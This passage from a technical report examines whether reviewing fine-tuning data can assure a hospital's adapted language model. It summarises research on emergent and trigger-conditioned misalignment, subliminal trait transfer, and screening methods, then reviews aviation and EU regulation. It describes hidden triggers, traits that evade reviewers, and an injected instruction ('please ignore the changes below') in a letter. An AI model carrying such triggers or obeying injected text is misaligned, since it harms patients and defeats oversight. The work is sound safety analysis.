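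These thresholds understate the risk because the tests had no cues from the training data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the prompt resembled the training data by asking for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Some misalignment was still detectable with 5% insecure code.

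Fine-tuning on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poisonous ingredients had the same effect. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The researchers call this *conditional misalignment*.

No study cited here establishes a safe level of bad data, and other measurements also suggest that small amounts affect the model. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active with 5% bad data, before any misaligned answers appeared. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that cleaner data reduced models' dishonesty but did not eliminate it.

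For the hospital, 5% would mean 600 flawed lists among the 12,000, and 25% would mean 3,000. Reviewers should notice contamination on that scale, since even at 5% a random check of 60 lists would have only a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of finding no errors. The hospital's mistakes would mostly be omissions by busy staff, and a forgotten drug is much weaker evidence of an author's intentions than advice never to see a doctor. The explanation in terms of characters therefore suggests that such errors would do little outside the task. Errors that all come from one ward or one template are more worrying, because the recipe experiment suggests that their effects might appear only in similar letters. When the hospital tests the model, it should include general questions in the format of a discharge letter and repeat them for each site's template.

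### Countermeasures during training

Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways to prevent emergent misalignment while a model trains on harmful data. The simplest is to mix in ordinary examples. Another penalises the model for drifting away from the base model, by minimising

training error + λ × D(adapted model, base model),

where D measures how far the two models' predictions differ on the training data and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both models have to process each example, but with a low-rank adapter the integrator can get the base model's predictions by switching the adapter off.

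They also tried choosing the ordinary examples more carefully. They scored each candidate by

s = (E_bad − E_good) / (E_good + ε),

where E_bad is the average prediction error of several deliberately misaligned models, E_good is the error of a well-behaved one, and ε is a small constant that stops very low errors from dominating the ranking. A high score marks an answer that a good model would readily give and a bad one would not. Many of the top examples were refusals, and training on them made the model less coherent, so the researchers filtered those out.

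The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers to general questions. Each figure comes from one run.

| Training method | Legal advice | Medical advice | Security advice | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data alone | 25.3% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 4.0% |
| Penalty on drift | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 5% ordinary data, random | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
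| 5% ordinary data, selected | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Prompt that explains the flaw | 16.5% | 9.8% | 17.9% | 1.9% |

The penalty worked well but could prevent legitimate learning. When the researchers taught the model arithmetic with the meanings of the symbols swapped, its accuracy stayed at its starting level with the penalty but reached 30% to 38% without it. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. Medication lists are fairly close to what a base model would write, so the hospital could probably use such a penalty without much harm to learning.

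Random ordinary data had a different side effect. In models trained on security advice, it raised the share of incoherent answers from 19% to 26%. Selecting the data avoided this, and so did having the original model write the answers to the added prompts. *Activation Oracles* (2025) provides further evidence that mixing helps, at least on standard questions. Of six models trained on half bad advice and half general chat, only one showed significant misalignment, at 18%. But Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment in models trained on mixtures, so a good score on standard questions doesn't prove that the added data removed the problem.

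*Inoculation prompting* changes the training prompts instead. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, adding the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every example. When they tested the model without the instruction, it answered in English, often in capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

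One of two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* describes preventing emergent misalignment by telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant. This greatly reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 when the training data contained insecure code, examples of cheating on tasks, or harmless but unpopular tastes in art and music, and the model still learned the narrow behaviour. A similar-looking prompt that didn't mention any flaw had no such benefit, so the prompt's meaning matters. The strength of the instruction may matter as well, since the other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a case of overinoculation, in which training pushed a trait in the opposite direction.

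The table shows a much weaker benefit in the small Qwen model, and the method can leave triggers behind. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, trained on insecure code with this method, gave misaligned answers when a prompt merely called it a truth-seeking AI. In the dictator experiment, they inoculated the model with an instruction to adopt unexpected characters when role-playing. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be the dictator without a prompt. The models did so almost every time when given the training instruction again, and often even when given the opposite instruction. Training on the model's own outputs, or including written reasoning in the examples, reduced these side effects but did not eliminate them.

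Further fine-tuning on good examples can sharply reduce misalignment, but it may not remove it completely. Wang and colleagues used 120 examples of secure code to bring GPT-4o's misalignment down from about 15% to 0.1%. Rao and colleagues also saw a misaligned model recover within 40 examples, and it then seemed to resist further bad training. But their good answers were much longer than their bad ones, and the resistance disappeared once they matched the lengths. Dubiński and colleagues gave their insecure-code model 10,000 good examples, and it still produced misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt resembled its old training data, about ten times the rate without that cue.

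When an integrator knows about a flaw, correcting the examples is usually better than inoculation. Inoculation makes more sense when correction would be too expensive. If the hospital discovered that one site's lists always left out stopped drugs, it could ask staff to redo the lists, or it could remove those examples or add a line to each saying that the list omits stopped drugs. The line would be true and would give the model a reason for the omission other than carelessness. The hospital would then have to check that letters from that site, and prompts with similar wording, don't bring the omission back.

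## Whether reviewing the data reveals what it will teach

If one site's lists leave out stopped drugs, the hospital's reviewers can find the fault by comparing the lists with the letters. But the readability premise holds only if a competent review reveals whatever the data will teach. Emergent misalignment is a problem for this premise, since a reviewer might spot insecure code without foreseeing its effect on the model's answers to questions about boredom. *Subliminal learning* is a bigger problem, because the examples contain no visible flaw.

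### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. They gave one model, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) telling it that it loved owls. The teacher then continued short lists of numbers, and the researchers discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining answers, leaving out the system prompt. According to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

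Few integrators train on lists of numbers, so Gisler and colleagues tried ordinary sentences. They prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, and used a second model to reject any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A student trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than a student whose teacher had no such prompt. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles and under 3 for wolves and elephants, with no clear effect for owls. The gain for dolphins was still 18.1 points when the original sentences attacked them, although someone reading that data would probably have predicted that the student would choose dolphins less often.

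Traits more useful or more worrying than a favourite animal can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. They then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers reached 59.8% on letter counting. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student trained only on number sequences, yet answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none of those with male names.

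The French student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than finished text. When an integrator trains a model on machine-written text, the setup is closer to the letter-counting experiment, where the student learned only from the answers.

### Why a shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical explanation. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights, and that a little training changes the teacher's weights by t. Let J be the matrix that describes how small weight changes alter the model's outputs on some unrelated prompts. The teacher's outputs on those prompts then differ from the student's by about Jt. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

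s = η JᵀJ t,

where η is the step size. The product of the two changes shows whether they point the same way:

t · s = η ‖Jt‖² ≥ 0.

Whatever the prompts are about, the student's step therefore points partly in the same direction as the teacher's, unless the teacher's training left its outputs on those prompts unchanged. Even then, the student's step does not point away from the teacher's.

This covers only small steps and a teacher whose weights have changed, so it doesn't apply to a teacher given only a system prompt, which doesn't change the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the prompt acts much like a single direction added to the model's internal state, and that the student learns to add that direction itself.

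The argument no longer holds when the two models start from different weights, because a change to one model may not have the same effect in the other. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examined the condition more closely using small Pythia models, mostly with 160 million parameters. Tang and colleagues counted a training run as showing transfer if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

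| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

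The effect nearly vanishes without a shared base model, but there are exceptions. One student gained 61 points despite having different starting weights and data order.

Whether a trait transfers also depends on how the integrator trains the model. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher prompted to love cats. A fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, and one trained with a rank-1 adapter named them 87% of the time. The researchers picked the learning rate that gave the strongest effect for each method, so 87% is close to a worst case. With 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. This contradicts the conclusion of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) that the effect disappears without adapters.

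Feng and colleagues also found that penalties on weight changes strengthened the transfer. In preference training, a stronger constraint to stay close to the original model also strengthened it, although a similar constraint reduced emergent misalignment in experiments by Kaczér and colleagues. The same data can thus be nearly harmless with one training recipe but not with another, so a reviewer could not tell from the data alone whether training on it would be harmful.

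### Data that another model wrote

Doctors and staff wrote the hospital's letters and lists, so these carry no traits from a teacher model. That could change if the hospital later used a model to draft lists or write artificial letters about rare drugs. Even a model that only chooses the better of two answers might pass on its traits, since *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) describes biased AI judges shifting a student model's behaviour through those choices alone.

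If the hospital protects refusals by having the untouched base model draft the lists, this risk should be small, because that model's t in the formula above is zero. The risk is greater with last year's adapted model, someone else's fine-tuned version of the same base model, or a system prompt that gives the drafting model a strong character. A drafting model from another family would be safer, but the hospital would have to check which model it was built from, since many medical models with their own names derive from Llama.

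Reviewers can detect some hidden signals. In a related effect called phantom transfer, a teacher model's answers to everyday instructions pass on a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, even to unrelated models. Feng and colleagues report that people and AI judges can often find subtle traces of the preference in those answers. Transfer between unrelated models may therefore depend on meaning that a careful reader could notice. For models with a shared base, Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that produced it. The hospital could do both if it recorded the model, version and prompt behind every machine-written example.

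### Forecasts from the model's internal state

If reading the text is not enough, an integrator can look at how the base model processes it. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed *persona vectors* for this in 2025. To find one for flattery, say, researchers collect answers that show flattery and answers that don't, and record the model's internal state as it processes each. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

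v = average state with the trait − average state without it.

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) instead fits a regression to graded personality scores, which can capture degrees of a trait.

To screen a fine-tuning set, the integrator runs each example through the base model and measures how far the state at the answer lies along v. It then subtracts the same measurement for the base model's own answer to that prompt. If a(x, y) is the average state for answer y to prompt x, and y₀ is the base model's answer, the score is

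average of [a(x, y) − a(x, y₀)] · v / ‖v‖.

A high score suggests that training on the data will push the model towards the trait. The measurement takes little compute because it needs no training.

It is less certain that screening the data can predict what it will teach. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight trait directions to compare two ways of implanting the same seven false facts in a model. Only the flattery direction separated the two training sets for every fact, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The researchers could not treat even this difference as a clear sign of misalignment, and they did not expect to see it in data written another way. Their screen also could not flag problems outside its eight traits.

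In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged the base model's internal state over the training examples instead of using named directions. They then added a multiple of that average to the model's internal state while it answered test questions, without fine-tuning it. They tried this on data carrying hidden preferences that neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected. The table shows how often a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model named each favourite.

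| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecast was good for pandas and the United Kingdom, far too low for Reagan, and in the wrong direction for New York. The researchers also tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, a choice an integrator couldn't make before knowing the outcome.

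In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported that a model's internal state before fine-tuning partly predicts its alignment scores afterwards. They recorded Qwen models' internal states on hundreds of test questions and measured each state along 150 random directions. They then fitted a statistical model that used these measurements to predict the Qwen models' scores after fine-tuning on risky financial advice or insecure code. It explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores on questions left out of the fit. The relationship disappeared when the scores were shuffled, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

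This forecast identifies which questions are likely to get bad answers, not which training sets are harmful, and it requires scores from at least one fine-tuned model. The hospital could use it to choose questions for the next round of tests, but not to clear its letters before training. The study covered only low-rank adapters on Qwen models and examined one layer at a time.

### AI reviewers

A capable language model can read all 12,000 letters, so it is an obvious substitute for a human reviewer. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models predict the effects of fine-tuning. Their benchmark has over 5,000 questions, each asking whether a particular data set will noticeably increase a particular failure, such as deception, in a particular model. The predicting models saw 100 training examples and a description of the target model.

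On a test with equal numbers of yes and no cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then split the task in two. An AI auditor searched the whole data set for corrupting patterns, and a second step scored how consistently and how broadly those patterns pushed towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical model combined these scores with how often the failure had appeared in other fine-tuning runs and how prone the target model already was to it. This raised accuracy to 69.7%.

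That result gives the readability premise some support, since the data contain usable clues and the choice of data set mattered more than the choice of model or failure. The test was also hard, because the researchers had selected many of the flawed examples for their ability to evade a safety monitor. But 69.7% accuracy provides little assurance. About 22% of the original test cases turned out badly. If the forecaster were equally accurate on good and bad cases, an all-clear would lower the chance of a given failure only from 22% to about 11%.

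Removing the flagged examples from a large public collection of conversations usually improved the trained models' answers to multiple-choice questions about misbehaviour, but made little difference in open-ended audits.

### Tracing behaviour back to examples

When a fault appears after training, an integrator may want to know which examples caused it. *Influence estimates* try to answer this without retraining the model. For a training example z and an answer q, the usual formula is

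influence of z on q ≈ g_q · H⁻¹ g_z.

The gradients g_z and g_q measure how the model's error on z and on q changes with each weight, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. The result estimates how much the error on q would fall if z counted slightly more in training.

For the hospital's 8-billion-parameter model, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so practical methods must approximate it. Using only an adapter's weights shrinks the calculation but ignores everything the supplier's data contributed. The formula also describes a small adjustment around a finished model, so it may poorly predict what would happen if the hospital removed an example and trained again. Chen and colleagues say that tracing failures to their source data and filtering that data is slow and expensive.

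Sometimes no single example is responsible for the transfer. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random draws that matched the teacher's only in how often each number came first in a sequence. In small Pythia models, the replacements still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer. The signal was in the frequencies across thousands of examples, so the examples ranked most influential might not look odd.

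The hospital could instead retrain its adapter four times, leaving out a different site's letters each time, and see whether the fault disappears. This would directly test whether a site's letters cause the fault, provided the hospital repeated the runs to allow for chance. But like an influence estimate, retraining can only explain a fault that somebody has already noticed.

### Comparing the model before and after

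Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning requires no theory about the data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran random web text unrelated to the fine-tuning subject through models before and after narrow fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in internal state over the first five tokens. They translated this difference into related words. When they added it to the model's internal state as it wrote, the text often resembled the fine-tuning data.

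An AI investigator that had the results but had not seen the training data identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 test models, after sending at most five prompts to each pair of models. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with fifty prompts. The method also recovered a preference for cats from a model trained on number sequences, which no one could have found by reading the numbers. The investigator with the results described the details of the training well for only 30% of the models.

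The hospital's letters are narrow enough that a comparison would probably produce words about drugs and discharge. These would confirm what the hospital already knows, and this stronger signal could hide a smaller, unwanted one. Mixing in unrelated text also weakens the traces. Adding a tenth as much unrelated text as training data reduced them substantially, and when the amounts were equal, the investigators mostly failed. General chat training left almost no trace. Mixing in ordinary data is also a defence against emergent misalignment, so using it could make any remaining problem harder to find.

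Inspecting a model's weights can also reveal its traits. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the planted trait of nearly every student model from its weights alone, including traits that did not appear in the images the student helped to generate.

A hospital measuring an adapted model along persona vectors could in good faith report very different figures, depending on which model processes the answers. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reports that an adapted model's answers shifted by 0.06 standard deviations along a direction linked to the usual assistant character when the original model processed them, and by 0.63 when the adapted model processed them.

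Comparing outputs avoids that problem, but the result depends on the prompts. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that told the student it was ChatGPT. With that prompt, the student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourites. It did so in 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model. A tester who used the default prompt would have concluded that the preference had faded. The hospital should therefore test with the exact prompt it will use in service, and with others that staff might use.

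Comparing the base and adapted models also requires a control. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences rose and fell during fine-tuning even when the data contained no intended signal. A difference between the two models could be drift of this kind, and a similar training run on neutral data would help show whether it is.

Rare conditions are the hardest to cover because, as with an unknown bias, a random sample of letters may contain too few affected cases to show a difference. Comparing more letters from the archive won't help if the trigger never occurs in them, as with the female names that switched a model into French in a test based on numbers.

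### What the hospital could claim from each check

A human review can support the claims that the lists are correct, the letters suit the job, and the hospital knows where every example came from. These claims about the data support a prediction about the model only for faults whose effects reviewers already understand, such as lists that always omit stopped drugs.

An automated screen can support a claim that the data show no strong sign of named traits when a particular base model processes them. The hospital should report how often the screen misses known problems, and repeat the screen if it changes the base model. A bad result justifies investigation, but the hospital should not reduce its testing because of a clean one.

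Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning gives direct evidence about the adapted model, including effects that no review of the letters could have predicted. It can support a claim that the model's behaviour has not changed by more than a stated amount on the kinds of input tested, with the prompts used. This is better evidence for the containment premise than any reading of the data, although it doesn't show whether behaviour has changed on untested inputs.

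## What regulators and standards ask for when a model is adapted

An integrator usually has to convince a regulator or an outside assessor as well as itself. None of the official texts discussed here allows a safety argument to rest entirely on fine-tuning data, but several require little information about the base model's training data. An integrator that meets only those requirements is assuming either that nothing harmful carries over from pretraining or that its final tests will detect whatever does.

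Aviation has the most detailed guidance on reusing trained models. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and lists numbered objectives for anyone seeking approval for one. The paper isn't binding, but EASA can apply it to a particular project and planned to base later rules on it. EASA left generative language models for a later issue, so applying these objectives to a model like the hospital's is an extrapolation.

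### Two routes for a model that someone else trained

EASA warns that a model may give inaccurate results on another task or in another operating domain, because developers generally train it for a specific task, on data that match a specific domain. Before reusing a model, an applicant must therefore carry out an impact assessment (objective RU-01). The applicant compares the model's intended behaviour, operating domain and performance with what the new system needs, and checks the technical documents, the licence and the level of rigour that the new use demands.

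If the hospital followed this guidance, it could check the licence and measure the performance without much trouble. Comparing the operating domains would be harder, because suppliers build general-purpose language models to handle almost any text, which leaves no narrower domain to compare with discharge letters.

EASA's off-the-shelf route is for applicants that use a bought or open-source model unchanged. They collect data only to test the model. They can use the supplier's documents to show that most of the objectives about training are met, but if those documents are insufficient, they must meet the objectives themselves.

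That condition is a serious obstacle for anyone using a large language model, because an integrator cannot make up for missing records of a training run it didn't carry out. One objective requires a quantified *generalisation bound*, a limit on how much worse the model will do on new inputs than on its training data. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, write that applicants typically combine theory with extensive testing to meet this objective, and that EASA has a research project to find practical methods.

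A textbook bound illustrates the difficulty. If b bits are enough to describe a model and developers chose it using n independent examples, then with 95% confidence

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((b ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n).

The hospital's model has 8 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, b is 128 billion, and with 12,000 letters the square root comes to about 1,900. This is useless, since an error rate can't exceed 1. Counting only an adapter with 20 million parameters reduces the figure to 96, which is still useless. For 12,000 test letters that played no part in training, the model is already fixed, so b is zero and the square root is 0.011. The true error rate is then at most about one percentage point above the test error rate. Researchers have found tighter bounds for trained models, but the hospital would get a usable figure much more easily by testing.

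When an applicant trains the model further, EASA's transfer-learning route applies. The applicant has to meet all fifteen learning objectives and nearly all the data management objectives, for the data sets it is about to use. On the most natural reading, these objectives cover the applicant's own data and training run. For the starting model, EASA asks the applicant to keep track of the version and documents and to pay specific attention to quality assurance, but not to reconstruct the data behind it.

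The hospital could therefore meet the data objectives with its 12,000 letters while knowing nothing about the trillions of tokens in the supplier's pretraining data. If an assessor accepted that as enough, the hospital and the assessor would both be relying on the determination and displacement premises.

EASA's explanation of transfer learning shows why this might have seemed reasonable. In it, early layers detect edges and colours, which are useful for many tasks, and final layers learn the particular job. A layer that detects edges holds little information about a drug such as tamoxifen. But a language model's inherited weights hold facts, associations and habits, and even the image classifier that had learned to look for chain-link fences carried its bias into a task with no fences in it.

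Beyond the data, EASA also requires the applicant to test the finished model's stability and robustness, including on inputs from outside the operating domain. These tests would be the natural place for the hospital to look for emergent misalignment, although EASA's examples are conditions such as snow and fog.

### Deactivating functions that nobody needs

Two more objectives apply to the starting model on either route. The applicant must analyse the model's functions to confirm that they suit the new system (RU-02). The applicant must also identify the functions it won't use and prepare to deactivate them (RU-03). EASA's example is a complex model needed for only a limited set of its functions.

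RU-03 states something close to the displacement premise as an instruction. If a vision network has one output for aircraft and another for birds, an engineer could follow RU-03 by disconnecting the bird output. In a language model, the same weights serve every function, and nobody has a complete list of the functions. The hospital could name some it doesn't need, such as writing code or obeying instructions inside a letter, but there is no separate part to disconnect. It also couldn't rely on further training to remove them, because models easily recover supposedly deleted knowledge.

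The hospital could instead deactivate functions through the surrounding software. For example, if that software restricts output to entries from a drug dictionary, nobody can get code out of the system. This approach is probably the most workable reading of RU-03 for a language model.

But an unused function can still affect a permitted output. Suppose a doctor's letter includes a pasted email with the words "please ignore the changes below". The model's tendency to follow instructions could make it leave out a stopped drug, and the output would still be a valid list of dictionary entries. Before the hospital could claim to have deactivated this function, it would have to test letters that contain instructions, and the claim would cover only the kinds of instruction it had tested.

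### Models that already have approval

EASA has a separate procedure for changing a model that is already part of an approved system. For each objective, it shows where the applicant can reuse evidence from the earlier project. If the model is moved to new computing hardware, the evidence for all fifteen learning objectives remains valid. If it is used at a different airport, the applicant must meet twelve of them again. If it is given a new function, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft, the applicant must meet all fifteen again.

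The hospital has no complete records for the original model, so it can use neither this procedure nor York's transfer assurance.

Regulators also limit the harm from remaining errors by restricting where developers can use machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only models trained offline by supervised learning, and none in components at aviation's two highest assurance levels. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications. In one of the first, Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who make the decision. Collins told the FAA which data sets it used, how it collected and curated them, and how it trained the network. An integrator that fine-tunes a supplier's language model could provide this information only for its own fine-tuning.

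### European aviation proposals since 2024

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications on AI in NPA 2025-07. EASA describes them as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include requirements on data. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative models for later, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). A second proposal will connect the general framework to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

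Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that organisations would have to use training, validation and test data that accurately represent the conditions in which the system will operate, and trace where the data came from. A certified system could not keep learning in service. If these rules applied to the hospital, it could add 300 letters from a new ward only by retraining the model offline and putting the new version through a documented change process.

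If assessors applied the requirement for representative data to all of a model's training data, they would exclude almost every general-purpose base model. They could apply it only to the integrator's data, but they would then need other evidence about the rest.

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds guidance on reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit knowledge), and systems that operate without a person present (EASA, 2026). mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial guide to the opening chapters, reports that large language models are now in scope. It describes a "cautious door" for off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on how critical their role can be and careful evaluation of their performance. If the final version keeps this approach, an integrator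 would rely less on the supplier's records and more on its own tests and on giving the model a less critical role.

In September 2026, EASA (2026) told aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". For an adapted model, that process includes the supplier's pretraining, so this principle counts against the replacement claim.

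The same paper suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. A pharmacist who reads every discharge letter from start to finish would meet that condition, but reading only the flagged changes would not be enough, because the pharmacist would not see any change that the tool failed to flag.

### Training data under the EU AI Act

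The AI Act applies across sectors, and its Article 10 covers high-risk systems, including medical device software that needs an outside conformity assessment. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The system's *provider*, which develops it and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, must also record where the data came from, examine them for bias and identify gaps. These duties closely match York's four headings, so Article 10 comes close to making the adequacy premise a legal requirement.

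The Act is much less clear about whose data the provider has to check. It defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. Taken literally, this includes the supplier's pretraining text, which was used to fit nearly all of those parameters. The hospital could not comply on that reading, because it can't record the origin of text it has never seen, and nobody could call a large sample of the web complete and free of errors for the purpose of reading discharge letters.

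On a narrower reading, the provider has to check only the data sets it uses itself. The hospital could do that for its letters and a separate test set, but it would have no evidence about the supplier's data and would again rely on determination and displacement. Article 10 does not make clear which reading is right for a system built on another company's model.

An integrator that only writes prompts for a supplier's model might try a third argument. Article 10 applies only to the test data when a provider develops a system without techniques that involve training, and the integrator could claim that this describes its own work. The result would resemble EASA's off-the-shelf route. The argument's weakness is that the system contains a trained model, even if the integrator didn't train it.

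Under the Act's recitals, a provider can use third parties to verify data governance. A supplier that wants to keep its data secret could therefore let one such body inspect them instead of showing them to every customer. Whichever reading is right, other articles require the provider to manage the risks of the finished system and to achieve suitable accuracy and robustness, so the hospital would still have to test the system even if the fine-tuning data were good.

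Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. The original provider must cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Companies that supply components, including general-purpose models, for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access they will give.

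This could help an integrator that buys a model under contract, but the hospital downloaded its model. Article 53 exempts most open-source suppliers from giving downstream companies the usual technical documentation, which covers the type and origin of the training data. They must still publish a summary of the training content, but the early summaries were too vague to show whether the data suit a medical task.

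The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. As adopted, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively. An integrator should check the current consolidated text for its deadline.

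### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

An integrator may also become the provider of a general-purpose *model*, which brings separate duties. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold, under which a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties, such as documenting the new training data, then cover only the modification.

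A common estimate of the number of arithmetic operations in training is

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens.

If the supplier trained the hospital's 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, it used about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³. One pass through the hospital's 6 million tokens takes about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the hospital would need more than 800,000 passes to reach the threshold. Even continued pretraining on 10 billion tokens would use less than a thousandth of the original computation.

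If an integrator can't find out how much computation the supplier used, the guidelines give fixed thresholds to use instead. For most models, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, which the hospital would reach after about 116,000 passes.

The computing power used in fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. The Commission's threshold only determines who has the duties of a model provider, and the hospital would have its high-risk duties however little it trained the model. An integrator that concluded its changes were minor because they fell below the threshold would be assuming the containment premise without evidence.

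Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a different test of whether a modification is substantial. They would keep a threshold for computing power but add *consequence scanning*, a check for whether the change introduces a new risk or worsens an existing one. They also recommend *failure mode and effects analysis*, an established method in which engineers rank possible failures by severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A missed instruction to stop a blood thinner would rank high for severity and difficulty of detection, although the training that caused it might have used very little computing power.

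Hacker and Holweg regard every output of an adapted model as the joint product of the supplier and the integrator. The supplier should test the base model on standard benchmarks and publish the results, and the integrator should test the adapted model in the setting where people will use it. Someone should also keep a copy of the base model so that investigators can give both versions the same input if the adapted model produces something harmful. If the base model behaves well under standard test conditions, Hacker and Holweg think it reasonable to attribute the fault to the integrator's changes to the model or use of it.

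Keeping a copy of the base model is good advice, and the hospital needs one to measure what fine-tuning has changed. The rule for attributing fault is harder to accept, because some failures depend on both the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on bad car maintenance advice can make a model act like villainous characters it learned from pretraining text. The base model would pass the standard tests, but the same examples might do little harm to a different base model. Comparing outputs before and after fine-tuning shows that fine-tuning triggered the failure, but doesn't rule out a contribution from the supplier's data.

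Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that substantially modifies a model should count as its provider under the AI Act and as a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which could make it liable for defects. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

### Medical devices, road vehicles and nuclear sites

The US Food and Drug Administration asks about pretraining more directly than EASA does. In its January 2025 draft guidance on review submissions for AI-enabled medical devices, the agency asks any maker that used a pretrained model to explain how it obtained the model and to specify the pretraining data set. This is easy for an image network pretrained on ImageNet, but a company using a third party's language model could probably do little more than repeat the supplier's list of source types. A reviewer would learn almost nothing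 from that list about whether the model confuses two drug names, and so would have to rely mostly on the tests on independent clinical data.

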